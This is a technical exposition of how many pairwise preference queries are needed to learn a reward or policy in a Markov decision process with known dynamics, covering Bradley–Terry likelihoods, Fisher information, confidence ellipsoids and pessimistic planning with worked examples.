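# How many pairwise preference queries are needed to learn a reward or policy when the dynamics are known

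## The learning problem when the dynamics are known

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from comparisons rather than from a numerical reward that someone has written down. A person, the labeller, looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent infers from many such answers which behaviour the labeller would rate highest. Developers have trained robots, game-playing programs and large language models partly in this way. Each answer takes a person's time, sometimes an expert's, so a good deal of theory concerns how many answers an agent needs.

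The number of preference queries an agent needs depends on what it already knows. In an unfamiliar environment, it has to learn both how the environment responds to its actions and what the labeller wants. When the dynamics are known, the agent has an exact probabilistic model of its environment and only has to learn what the labeller wants, which it can do only through preference queries. In each query, the labeller says which of two trajectories is better, which gives the agent one bit. The query complexity of a task is the number of preference queries a learner must make to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

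### Trajectories, rewards and answers

The usual model is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. It has S states, A actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode), a distribution ρ over initial states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) (the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′). One episode produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H). A policy π is a possibly random rule for choosing each action based on the current state or the episode's history so far.

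To connect trajectories with rewards, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, attach to each trajectory a vector φ(τ) of d numbers, its features, which the learner can compute. Often the features simply add up over the steps. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for instance, they count how often the trajectory visits each state-action pair, so that d = SA, and a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves has d = 400. The total reward is linear in the features:

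r(τ) = ⟨θ⋆, φ(τ)⟩.

The learner knows φ but not the weights θ⋆. Some such restriction on the reward is hard to avoid. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) point out in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* that if the reward could be any function of the whole trajectory, a learner would have to include each of the (SA)^H conceivable trajectories in at least one query to recover it.

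Labellers are not perfectly consistent, and the standard description of their inconsistency is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it,

P(τ preferred to τ′) = σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)) = σ(⟨θ⋆, x⟩), where x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′)

and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two equally good trajectories split the answers evenly, and a large difference in reward makes the answer almost certain. The vector x is the difference vector of the query. Nothing else about the two trajectories affects the answer, so two queries with the same difference vector are, for the learner, the same query.

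A small example will serve throughout. An agent makes two choices in a row, each time between action 0 and action 1, and nothing is left to chance. The first feature equals 1 if the agent takes action 1 at the first step, and the second feature does the same for the second step. The four possible trajectories therefore have features (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Let the true weights be (1, 0.4). The total rewards are then 0, 1, 0.4 and 1.4, and the best trajectory is (1,1). If the learner asks about (1,0) against (0,1), the reward difference is 0.6 and the labeller prefers (1,0) with probability σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65. All six possible queries look like this:

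| Query | Difference vector | Reward difference | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) against (0,0) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| (1,1) against (0,1) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| (1,0) against (0,0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| (1,0) against (0,1) | (1, −1) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| (1,1) against (1,0) | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| (0,1) against (0,0) | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Whether real answers follow such a pattern has to be tested on data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits a set of comparison probabilities if and only if each item can be given a positive number such that the odds between any two compared items equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds therefore multiply along a chain. In the example, the odds are 2.72 for (1,1) over (0,1) and 1.49 for (0,1) over (0,0),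 so the odds for (1,1) over (0,0) are their product, 4.06. If a labeller's odds do not multiply in this way, no reward function reproduces the answers.

It is also uncertain whether people judge behavior by total reward, as nearly all the query bounds in this literature assume. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected human comparisons of short clips from a delivery game on a grid in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They found that a model based on how far each clip falls short of optimal decisions predicted the answers better than a model based on the reward within the clip. The two models coincide when transitions are deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, as in the example above.

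### What a known model removes

Before asking anything, the learner can work out the expected features of any policy, φ(π) = E[φ(τ)]. When features add up over steps the calculation is routine. Start from the distribution ρ over initial states, apply the policy and the transition probabilities to get the distribution over states at step two, continue to step H, and at each step add the average features of the state-action pairs reached. By linearity, the value of the policy, meaning its expected total reward, is

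J(π) = ⟨θ⋆, φ(π)⟩.

In the example, a policy that tosses a fair coin at both steps has expected features (0.5, 0.5) and value 0.7. Every policy can be represented this way as a point in d-dimensional space, so finding the best one means maximising a linear function over those points. Given the weights, standard dynamic programming does this without further data, though it may take a lot of computing. If the features do not add up over steps, the best policy can depend on the whole history. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) describes the planning step of its algorithm, which has to allow for uncertainty about the reward, as computationally hard in general.

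Computing time is not labelling time, though. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, keep one count of steps taken in the environment and another of comparisons, because human answers often cost more than steps do. With known dynamics the learner needs no steps to explore, and the count of comparisons is the only one left. (Unknown transitions bring the other count back, and a later section takes them up.)

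What remains is a familiar statistical problem with a planning problem behind it. After n queries the learner holds difference vectors x₁, …, xₙ and answers y₁, …, yₙ, with yᵢ = 1 if the first trajectory won. It estimates the weights by logistic regression, which means choosing the θ that maximises

Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)) ].

The learner then plans as if the estimate θ̂ were the truth, or with some allowance for error. Pacchiano and colleagues subtract a small penalty on the length of θ and also confine the estimate to a ball of known radius. A penalty or bound is needed even in the example. If the learner asks three times about (1,0) against (0,0), the labeller prefers (1,0) all three times with probability 0.39, and the likelihood then keeps rising as θ₁ grows without limit.

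### Four goals

Papers on query complexity differ in what they want the queries to achieve, and a bound for one goal need not hold for another.

One goal is to estimate the weights accurately, and how hard this is depends on how error is measured. The ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ⋆ treats all directions alike. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) instead bounds the square root of (θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ⋆), where Σ is the average of the outer products xᵢxᵢᵀ of the queries' difference vectors. This weighted distance counts an error only to the extent that the queries tested its direction. Suppose every query in the example compares (1,1) with (0,1). The difference vector is always (1,0), so the answers give information about θ₁ but none about θ₂, and the weighted error can go to zero even if θ₂ is wrong. A learner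 that guesses −0.1 for θ₂ will choose action 0 at the second step and lose 0.4 of reward.

Many authors care only about the resulting behaviour. Their goal is an ε-optimal policy, a policy π̂ with J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ ε, where π⋆ is the best policy. Suppose the learner simply plans with θ̂. Then π̂ maximises ⟨θ̂, φ(π)⟩, so ⟨θ̂, φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂)⟩ cannot be positive, and subtracting it from the true shortfall gives

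J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ ⟨θ⋆ − θ̂, φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂)⟩.

Errors in the weights therefore matter only along directions in which the expected features of policies differ, and even those errors may not matter. In the example, any estimate with two positive weights leads to the best policy, including one as far off as (0.1, 7). Definitions of the shortfall vary. Zhan and colleagues measure it against a chosen target policy, which may not be the best one. When the initial state is a prompt to a language model, Zhu and colleagues average the shortfall over prompts, while some other authors use the largest shortfall on any prompt.

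A learner may instead have to order every pair correctly. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) fix a set of pairs and count the learner as successful only if ⟨θ̂, x⟩ has the same sign as ⟨θ⋆, x⟩ for all of them. The margin, which is the smallest absolute reward difference among the pairs, must be positive. It is 0.4 in the example, and the estimate (0.1, 7) now fails because it places (0,1) above (1,0). Zhao and Jun defend the stricter goal by observing that a reward model can pick the best of three responses and still confuse the second with the third. That is a good reason if the reward model has to grade many responses, but an agent that only has to act well gains little from labels that separate the second from the third. Drago and colleagues want a reward that is accurate for every state and action. They accept that this takes more queries than finding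 a good policy because they hope to reuse the reward for a new agent or in a slightly altered environment.

Regret, finally, charges the learner for what it does while learning. In round t of Pacchiano and colleagues' protocol the learner runs two policies, and the labeller compares the two trajectories that result. The regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σₜ [ J(π⋆) − ½ J(πₜ¹) − ½ J(πₜ²) ].

Asking about (1,0) against (0,1) adds 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7 to the regret. Running the best policy twice adds none, but in the example it also produces the difference vector (0,0) and an answer that is a coin toss. A learner judged by regret therefore has a reason to avoid informative queries about bad trajectories, unlike one judged only by its final policy. A policy drawn at random from the 2T that the learner ran has an expected shortfall of R_T/T, so regret that grows more slowly than T eventually yields a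 good policy. However, T counts rounds, and the number of queries can be different. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) counts queries separately from rounds.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Some features of the reward cannot be learned from any number of queries. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one such feature is an additive constant, because adding the same amount to the total reward of every trajectory changes no difference. In the linear model, a change in θ is undetectable if it is orthogonal to every difference vector that the learner can query. The two difference vectors in the example, (1,0) and (0,1), span the plane, so the example has no undetectable direction. When the features are visit counts over a fixed horizon, raising every weight by c is undetectable because the counts always sum to H, so every trajectory's total reward rises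 by cH. Zhu and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the weights to sum to zero. Drago and colleagues let the reward depend on the step as well, which leaves one free constant per step.

With a fixed horizon, the missing constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Knox and colleagues show that it can change the best policy when episodes can end early. For example, if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step's reward leaves comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged, but the best policy now avoids the goal for as long as it can.

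*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in discounted tasks without a time limit, Bradley–Terry comparisons between whole trajectories determine the reward up to two ambiguities. The first is the reward of transitions that can never occur. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number to each state, the same for all initial states, and adds to each transition's reward the discounted number of the next state minus the number of the current one. In a trajectory's discounted sum, these additions cancel except for the initial state's number, so every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount. Neither ambiguity affects the best policy in the environment where the reward was learned, but the first can matter if someone later uses the reward where those transitions do occur.

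Noise-free answers, where the labeller always picks the trajectory with more reward, reveal less than noisy ones. They also hide the scale of the reward, since the weights (1, 0.4) and (10, 4) produce identical answers. In the example, they don't determine the ratio of the weights either, because (1, 0.9) orders all four trajectories in the same way. Noisy answers reveal more because the frequency of errors depends on the size of the difference in reward. A learner that knows the probability is 0.65 can invert the logistic function to get a difference of 0.6, which it could not do if it knew only which trajectory wins.

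If transitions are random, noise-free preferences may not identify even the best policy. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action yields 0, and a risky one is equally likely to yield a win or a loss of 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, and the safe one is better if the win is worth 9. A noise-free labeller ranks win above safe above loss in both cases, so a learner can't tell which action is better even with answers to every possible query. With Bradley–Terry answers, the learner can tell in principle, but the labeller would prefer the safe outcome to the win only about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Telling these rates apart takes thousands of repetitions, so large reward differences can greatly increase the number of queries needed.

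### Which pairs, and who picks them

Bounds also depend on which trajectories may appear in a query. Drago and colleagues allow any sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the transition probabilities rule out, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their learner can swap a single state-action pair in a trajectory and so ask directly about the difference between two rewards. In Pacchiano and colleagues' protocol, the learner chooses only policies, and the labeller sees the trajectories they produce. A different first action then usually leads to different later states, so the difference vector mixes the rewards of all of them. Xu and colleagues cite this lack of free choice as a reason the problem is harder than its counterparts without states. Known dynamics narrow the gap, because a learner with an exact model can construct any possible trajectory without waiting for it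 to occur. But a learner limited to possible trajectories may still be unable to match a bound proved for freely constructed pairs.

The pairs to compare can be chosen in three ways. With fixed data, the comparisons come from a process that the learner did not control. With a designed batch, the learner selects all its queries before it receives any answers. With adaptive querying, it chooses each query based on the earlier answers. The word "offline" is ambiguous, since Zhan and colleagues use it for fixed data and Drago and colleagues use it for a designed batch.

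## How accurately comparisons determine the reward

However the pairs were chosen, the learner estimates the reward weights from n difference vectors and n answers. How far the estimate might be from the true weights depends on which pairs the labeller compared as well as how many. Most of what follows assumes that the pairs were chosen before any answer arrived, as with fixed data or a designed batch, and that the answers are independent given the pairs.

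### The likelihood and its maximiser

Under weights θ, the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers simplifies to

L(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ − log(1 + e^⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) ].

This is the logistic-regression objective in a shorter form. Its gradient is

∇L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)) xᵢ.

In the gradient of the log-likelihood, each answer contributes its difference vector multiplied by the answer (0 or 1) minus the probability of a win under θ. These contributions sum to zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. If the learner in the running example asks only about (0,1) against (0,0), this happens when the predicted probability of a win equals the observed frequency. The estimate of θ₂ is then the logarithm of the observed odds, so 60 wins in 100 give log(60/40) ≈ 0.41.

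L is concave, so any local maximum is global, but it has no maximum if, for instance, all answers to that one query agree. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only weights of length at most B. Li and Xu (2026) prove in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that this limit is unnecessary when there are enough answers. For any fixed set of pairs that determines the weights, L has a unique finite maximiser with high probability once n exceeds a multiple of d^(3/2). The multiple includes logarithms and grows with the unevenness of the design and the largest reward difference. This many answers is sufficient, but a particular data set may need far fewer.

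### What one answer is worth

Differentiating once more gives the curvature of the log-likelihood,

∇²L(θ) = −Σᵢ σ′(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic function. The answers yᵢ have dropped out, so the curvature at any given θ depends only on the queries. At the true weights, the contribution of a single query, with its sign reversed, is the Fisher information of that query:

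I(x) = σ′(⟨θ⋆, x⟩) xxᵀ.

Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, on average, around the truth. The outer product xxᵀ is a d-by-d matrix of rank one, so one query gives information about only one direction in weight space. The slope sets how much information the query gives. It equals 1/4 when the two trajectories are equally good and falls towards zero as the answer becomes certain.

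These two factors can conflict. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing comparisons for language-model training, describes the Fisher information as a balance between spreading comparisons widely in feature space and avoiding trivial ones. In the example, (1,1) against (0,0) has a slope of only 0.16, while (0,1) against (0,0) has 0.24. But the first query's difference vector has squared length 2, compared with 1 for the second, so the first query carries more information in total (0.32 against 0.24, adding up the diagonal of each matrix).

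The total Fisher information is the sum of the information from each independent answer. *Rank Centrality* (2012), a paper on ranking items from pairwise comparisons, restates the classical result that for large n the error θ̂ − θ⋆ is approximately normal, with mean zero and covariance equal to the inverse of the total Fisher information. The Cramér–Rao inequality, which Li and Xu apply to this model, implies that no unbiased estimator has a smaller covariance.

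In the running example, n answers comparing (0,1) with (0,0) give a total information of 0.24n about θ₂, so the standard error is 1/√(0.24n). With n = 100 the standard error is 0.204, and the true weight of 0.4 is 1.96 standard errors above zero. About 100 answers are therefore enough to determine the sign of the second weight, and so the right action at the second step, at 95% confidence. The first weight is larger, so about 20 answers comparing (1,0) with (0,0) determine its sign at the same confidence.

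How many answers are enough depends on how the learner uses its estimate. If it simply acts on the estimate, only the sign matters, and 100 answers give the right sign about 97% of the time. If it acts only when a 95% confidence interval excludes zero, 100 answers will be too few about half the time, because the estimate must exceed about 0.4 and is equally likely to fall below that. Even 200 answers will be too few about one time in five.

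Comparing only (1,0) with (0,0) would never determine the sign of θ₂, because the Fisher information matrix of the answers is zero in every entry except the first.

For linear rewards, Li and Xu prove that the answer probabilities determine the weights if and only if the difference vectors xᵢ span the whole space, or equivalently, the sum of the outer products xᵢxᵢᵀ is positive definite. In one of their examples, which uses the same four feature vectors as the running example, the labeller compares only (1,1) with (0,0) and (1,0) with (0,1). The answer probabilities for the first query determine θ₁ + θ₂ and those for the second determine θ₁ − θ₂, which together give both weights. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the classical ranking model, in which each item has a separate score and each difference vector contains a single 1 and a single −1. In that model, two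 unconnected pairs would not determine how the items in one pair compare with those in the other. Because trajectories share features, the number of queries needed depends on the number of weights d and need not depend on the number of trajectories, which may be very large.

### The information matrix and the curvature constant

A learner cannot compute the Fisher information exactly, because the slopes depend on θ⋆. Most proofs therefore separate the part that the learner knows from the part that it has to bound. The known part is the information matrix,

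V = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which leaves the slopes out. For the other part, let R be the largest reward difference that the learner must allow for. The curvature constant κ is one over the smallest slope in that range:

κ = 1 / min σ′(z) over |z| ≤ R, which equals 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

The total Fisher information then lies between V/κ and V/4 in every direction. κ is never below 4. In the example, the largest reward difference is 1.4, which gives κ ≈ 6.3. But a learner that knows only that θ⋆ has length at most 2 must allow for differences of up to 2√2 ≈ 2.8, which gives κ ≈ 19. κ grows exponentially in R, and for long trajectories it can be the largest factor in a bound.

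Zhu and colleagues write γ for 1/κ. In their basic lemma, where each feature vector has length at most L, they state γ with R = LB, but their proof uses R = 2LB. The larger value is the safe one because the difference of two such vectors can have length 2L. For trajectories of H steps, they use R = 2HLB.

### A bound for finitely many answers

The normal approximation holds only in the limit and gives no guarantee at any particular n. Zhu and colleagues supply one. If V is invertible and θ⋆ has length at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

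‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ Cκ √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here Σ = V/n is the average outer product, ‖u‖_Σ means √(uᵀΣu), and C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The error scales as √(d/n) times the curvature constant. If V is not invertible, we can add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ, which adds a term λB² under the root.

The proof has three steps, which show where each factor comes from. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆, and let ℓ = −L/n be the average loss that θ̂ minimises.

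1. **The loss curves upwards.** The second derivative of ℓ at any permitted θ is an average of σ′(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢxᵢᵀ, and no slope is below 1/κ. The loss therefore rises above its tangent at θ⋆ by at least ‖Δ‖²_Σ / (2κ). This property is called strong convexity, and it holds only in the directions that the queries covered.

2. **The gradient at the truth is small.** At θ⋆ the gradient of ℓ is −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ, where pᵢ is the true probability of a win. Each term has mean zero, and yᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 1/4. Measured in the norm of Σ⁻¹, the expected squared length of the gradient is therefore at most (1/4n²) Σᵢ xᵢᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ. That sum equals nd whatever the queries were, so the expectation is at most d/(4n). A concentration inequality turns this into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ, at the price of the term log(1/δ).

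3. **The ratio of the two bounds the error.** Since θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ⋆). Combining this with the first step and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖Δ‖²_Σ / (2κ) ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ⋆)‖_{Σ⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_Σ, and dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ leaves an error of at most 2κ times the length of the gradient.

If we ignore the confidence term, the root-mean-square error is at most κ√(d/n). For 100 answers about the second weight alone (effectively d = 1) and κ = 6.3, this bound is 0.63, while the standard error was 0.20. Some of the gap comes from the proof, which uses the smallest possible slope in the first step and the largest possible variance in the second, although at the true weights the variance of an answer equals the slope of its query. The normal approximation uses this equality and gives √κ in place of κ.

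Li and Xu recover most of this loss for finite n. Once n passes a threshold that grows between d^(3/2) and d², depending on the shape of the Fisher information, they bound the squared distance between θ̂ and θ⋆ by the trace of the inverse average Fisher information divided by n, up to a constant and a logarithm of d. They also prove that, for any fixed set of pairs and enough answers, every estimator has a worst-case expected squared error of at least a constant times the trace of Σ⁻¹ divided by n. The upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithms and curvature factors, so no estimator can improve much on maximum likelihood for given pairs. Some limit on reward differences is necessary, because Li and Xu show that the worst-case error of any estimator grows without bound as the permitted differences do.

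The second step of the proof assumes that the answers are independent given the queries, which fails when a learner chooses its next pair based on earlier answers. Pacchiano and colleagues use a bound from Faury and colleagues that still holds in this case. It has the same form, with a penalty term added to V, and holds in all rounds simultaneously, but the factor d becomes roughly d log n.

### From an error in the weights to an error in value

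The bound confines θ⋆ to the set of weights θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ C²κ²(d + log(1/δ)).

This set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. It is narrow in directions that the queries tested often and wide in the others. Suppose the learner in the example has 100 answers about (1,0) against (0,0) and 25 about (0,1) against (0,0). Then V is diagonal with entries 100 and 25, and the ellipse is twice as long along θ₂ as along θ₁. Without the 25 answers, the ellipse would become a strip along θ₂, bounded in that direction only by the limit B.

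Enclosing the ellipsoid in a ball greatly overstates the error in the weights, though it gives a single number for their accuracy. Li and Xu point out that the ball puts the squared error at d times that of the worst direction, while the true figure is closer to the sum over directions. Suppose that in the grid world with d = 400, the queries cover 399 directions equally well and one direction a hundred times less. If each well-covered direction contributes one unit of squared error, the ball gives 400 × 100 = 40,000 units and the sum gives 399 + 100 = 499.

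The ellipsoid is also the more useful shape for an agent that has to act. The learner's error in the value difference between two policies π and π′ is ⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this error is at most

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_V · ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹}.

The first factor is at most Cκ√(d + log(1/δ)) for every pair of policies. The second factor depends on the pair, and the learner can compute it without any answers to the queries. With the 125 queries above, the second factor is 0.10 for (1,1) against (0,1), which differ only at the first step, 0.20 for (1,1) against (1,0), which differ only at the second step, and 0.11 for (1,1) against the policy that tosses a coin at both steps. The learner therefore knows the difference in value for the first and third pairs about twice as precisely as for the second pair.

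Solving for n gives a first query count. To know the difference in value between π and π′ to within ε, it is enough to have

n ≥ C²κ²(d + log(1/δ)) q² / ε², where q = ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

Halving ε quadruples the number of queries. The number q measures how poorly the queries covered the direction in question, and it is infinite if they missed part of it. The factor d appears because the guarantee holds for all pairs of policies at once. The normal approximation for one pair chosen in advance has no such factor, but a planner needs the stronger guarantee because it searches over every policy and its choice depends on θ̂. The policy that looks best under θ̂ may still have a high estimated value because of a direction that the queries hardly tested, so many algorithms plan pessimistically, evaluating policies under the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid.

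### Rewards that are not linear

Much of this carries over to rewards that are not linear in known features, such as those a neural network computes. The measure of complexity has to change because d may no longer be meaningful.

The simplest case is a finite list of M candidate rewards, one of them true. For any wrong candidate, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true reward has expected value 1, so the probability that its log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by t or more is at most e^(−t). The probability that this happens for any candidate on the list is at most Me^(−t). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by more than log(M/δ). This bound grows slowly with M, since log M is about 7 for a thousand candidates and 14 for a million.

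For an infinite class, Zhan and colleagues replace the list with brackets. A bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, that enclose the probability of each answer for every pair of trajectories. Its width is the gap between the two functions, summed over both possible answers, and an ε-bracket has a width of at most ε. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets needed to enclose the preference probabilities of every reward in the class. A covering number counts representative members instead of brackets, and for preferences the two numbers are of the same order. A width of 1/n is small enough because the slack of one bracket compounds over n answers to a factor of at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e. So log N(1/n) can replace log M.

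Two more steps lead back to the reward. Zhan and colleagues first show that any reward whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum must predict nearly the right answer probabilities on pairs drawn like those in the data. They then divide by the slope of the logistic function to turn errors in probability into errors in reward, which brings in κ. The result is that, with high probability, every such reward r satisfies

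E[ ((r(τ) − r(τ′)) − (r⋆(τ) − r⋆(τ′)))² ] ≤ cκ² log(N(1/n)/δ) / n,

where r⋆ is the true reward, c is a constant and the average runs over pairs drawn in the same way as the data.

In the linear case, the left-hand side is the squared weight error in the norm of the expected outer product, so the bound again confines the error to an ellipsoid. The right-hand side matches the earlier bound up to a logarithmic factor. If trajectory features have length at most L, changing the weight vector by at most η changes any trajectory's reward by at most Lη and any preference probability by at most e^(2Lη) − 1. Covering a ball of radius B in d dimensions takes on the order of (B/η)^d balls of radius η. The logarithm of that number is d log(B/η), and Zhan and colleagues accordingly bound log N(ε) by a term of order d log(BL/ε).

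The general bound requires that the true reward belong to the class and that the learner find the maximum of the likelihood over the whole class, which training a neural network does not guarantee. It limits the error in reward differences but not in the weights. This seems sensible, since quite different weights in a neural network can compute the same reward. Zhu and colleagues tried to bound the error in the weights, but for rewards that are nonlinear in the weights, their bound contains a term that does not shrink as the labeller gives more answers.

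## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

A fixed dataset may contain thousands of comparisons that give information about some directions of the reward and only a few about others. A learner that treats the maximum-likelihood estimate as correct can then choose a very poor policy, however many comparisons there are in total.

### A failure of greedy planning

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a single choice among four options. The options have the same features as the four trajectories in the running example, but the true weights are now (−1, 0.1). (A third feature, which is zero for every option, allows the weights to sum to zero.) The rewards are −0.9 for (1,1), −1 for (1,0), 0 for (0,0) and 0.1 for (0,1), so (0,1) is the best option.

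Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between (1,1) and (1,0) and give information only about θ₂. The remaining comparison, between (1,0) and (0,0), gives the only information about θ₁. The labeller prefers the worse option in that comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. Unless the other answers are also very unusual, the estimate of θ₁ is then positive, and the greedy learner picks (1,1) or (1,0), so its shortfall is at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

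The maximum-likelihood bound controls a weighted distance, and the estimate still looks accurate in that distance because an error of e in θ₁ adds only e²/n to its square. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the weighted error shrank as expected, but the greedy policy remained poor.

In this construction, exactly one comparison concerns θ₁, however large n is. If a fixed share p of the comparisons concerned θ₁, the greedy learner would eventually get its sign right. About 20 direct answers settle the sign of a weight of size 1, so this would take about 20/p comparisons, or 20,000 if p is one in a thousand. Greedy planning can therefore work in the long run, but the number of answers it needs depends on the worst-covered direction that could mislead it.

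### Planning under the least favourable reward

A pessimistic learner gives each policy a score, which is the policy's value under the least favourable reward still consistent with the data. It then picks the policy with the highest score. For linear rewards, the consistent weights are those in the confidence ellipsoid around θ̂. Let β = Cκ√((d + log(1/δ))/n) be the radius of the ellipsoid in the weighted distance. If we ignore the limit on the length of the weights, the score is

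P(π) = min_θ ⟨θ, φ(π) − v⟩ = ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − β‖φ(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The vector v is the feature vector of some reference behaviour, so the score measures the policy's guaranteed improvement over the reference. The score depends on the known dynamics through φ(π).

If v = (0,0) in the example above and the ellipsoid contains the true weights, no option can score more than its true reward, so (1,1) scores at most −0.9 and (1,0) at most −1. The option (0,0) scores exactly 0. The pessimistic learner therefore avoids both bad options from the start and loses at most 0.1. As n grows, the score of (0,1) rises above 0 and the learner switches to it.

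The general proof is equally short. If the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, the score of the chosen policy π̂ is at most its true value relative to v. That score is also at least the score of the best policy π⋆, because the learner picked the highest. Therefore

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (J(π⋆) − ⟨θ⋆, v⟩) − P(π⋆) ≤ 2β‖φ(π⋆) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The right-hand side doesn't involve π̂, so for a pessimistic learner it is enough that the data cover the best policy relative to the reference. The corresponding bound for a greedy learner contains ‖φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. Since π̂ depends on errors that can't be predicted, the data have to cover every policy the greedy learner might choose. The same proof works with any other target policy in place of π⋆.

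The result depends heavily on the reference vector v. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data. In their own failure example, that would be (1,0), which appears in all n comparisons, and using it would do harm. Relative to (1,0), the data determine the value of (1,1) very well, but the value of (0,1) depends on θ₁, and only one answer in the data gives information about θ₁. At any usual confidence level, the pessimistic learner would choose (1,1) and lose 1. The theorem still holds, but its bound is too large to be useful because ‖φ(π⋆) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹} is now about √n.

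### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to rewards that need not be linear or even a sum over steps. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, takes as input the comparisons, the true transition probabilities, a slack ζ and a reference distribution μ_ref over trajectories. It has three steps.

1. **Fit a reward.** Find the reward r̂ in the class that maximises the likelihood of the answers.

2. **Build a confidence set.** Keep every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that of r̂. With ζ equal to a constant times log(N(1/n)/δ), where N is the bracketing number of the class, the set contains the true reward with high probability.

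3. **Plan for the worst case.** Return the policy that maximises, over all history-dependent policies π, the minimum over rewards r in the set of J_r(π) − E_{τ∼μ_ref}[r(τ)]. Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward of π under r.

The confidence set comes straight from the likelihood, so the algorithm needs no ellipsoid and no feature vectors.

The learner must subtract the reference value because comparisons give no information about a constant added to every trajectory's reward. If the class allowed arbitrary constants, every policy's worst-case value without the subtraction would be minus infinity. If rewards had to be at least 0, the least favourable version of each reward function would be the one shifted down until its lowest trajectory had reward 0. The learner would then in effect measure each policy against the trajectory with the lowest reward under that function, about which the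 data may contain almost no information. Subtracting the reference value cancels the constant and lets the learner choose a point of comparison that the data cover better.

To state the guarantee, suppose that each pair consists of one trajectory from a distribution μ₀ and another, independent one from μ₁. For a candidate reward r, let

e_r(τ, τ′) = (r⋆(τ) − r⋆(τ′)) − (r(τ) − r(τ′))

be its error on a pair. The coverage coefficient of a target policy π_tar is

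C = max{ 0, sup_r E_{τ∼π_tar, τ′∼μ_ref}[e_r(τ, τ′)] / √(E_{τ∼μ₀, τ′∼μ₁}[e_r(τ, τ′)²]) }.

The numerator is the amount by which r undervalues the target relative to the reference. The denominator is the typical size of r's errors on pairs like those in the data. C is large if some reward in the class fits the data well but badly undervalues the target. Overvaluing the target does no harm here, because the learner uses the least favourable reward.

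Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ √( c C²κ² log(N(1/n)/δ) / n )

for a constant c. To come within ε of the target, it is therefore enough to have on the order of C²κ² log(N(1/n)/δ)/ε² comparisons. The proof follows the linear one, with the likelihood bound on errors over data pairs in place of the ellipsoid.

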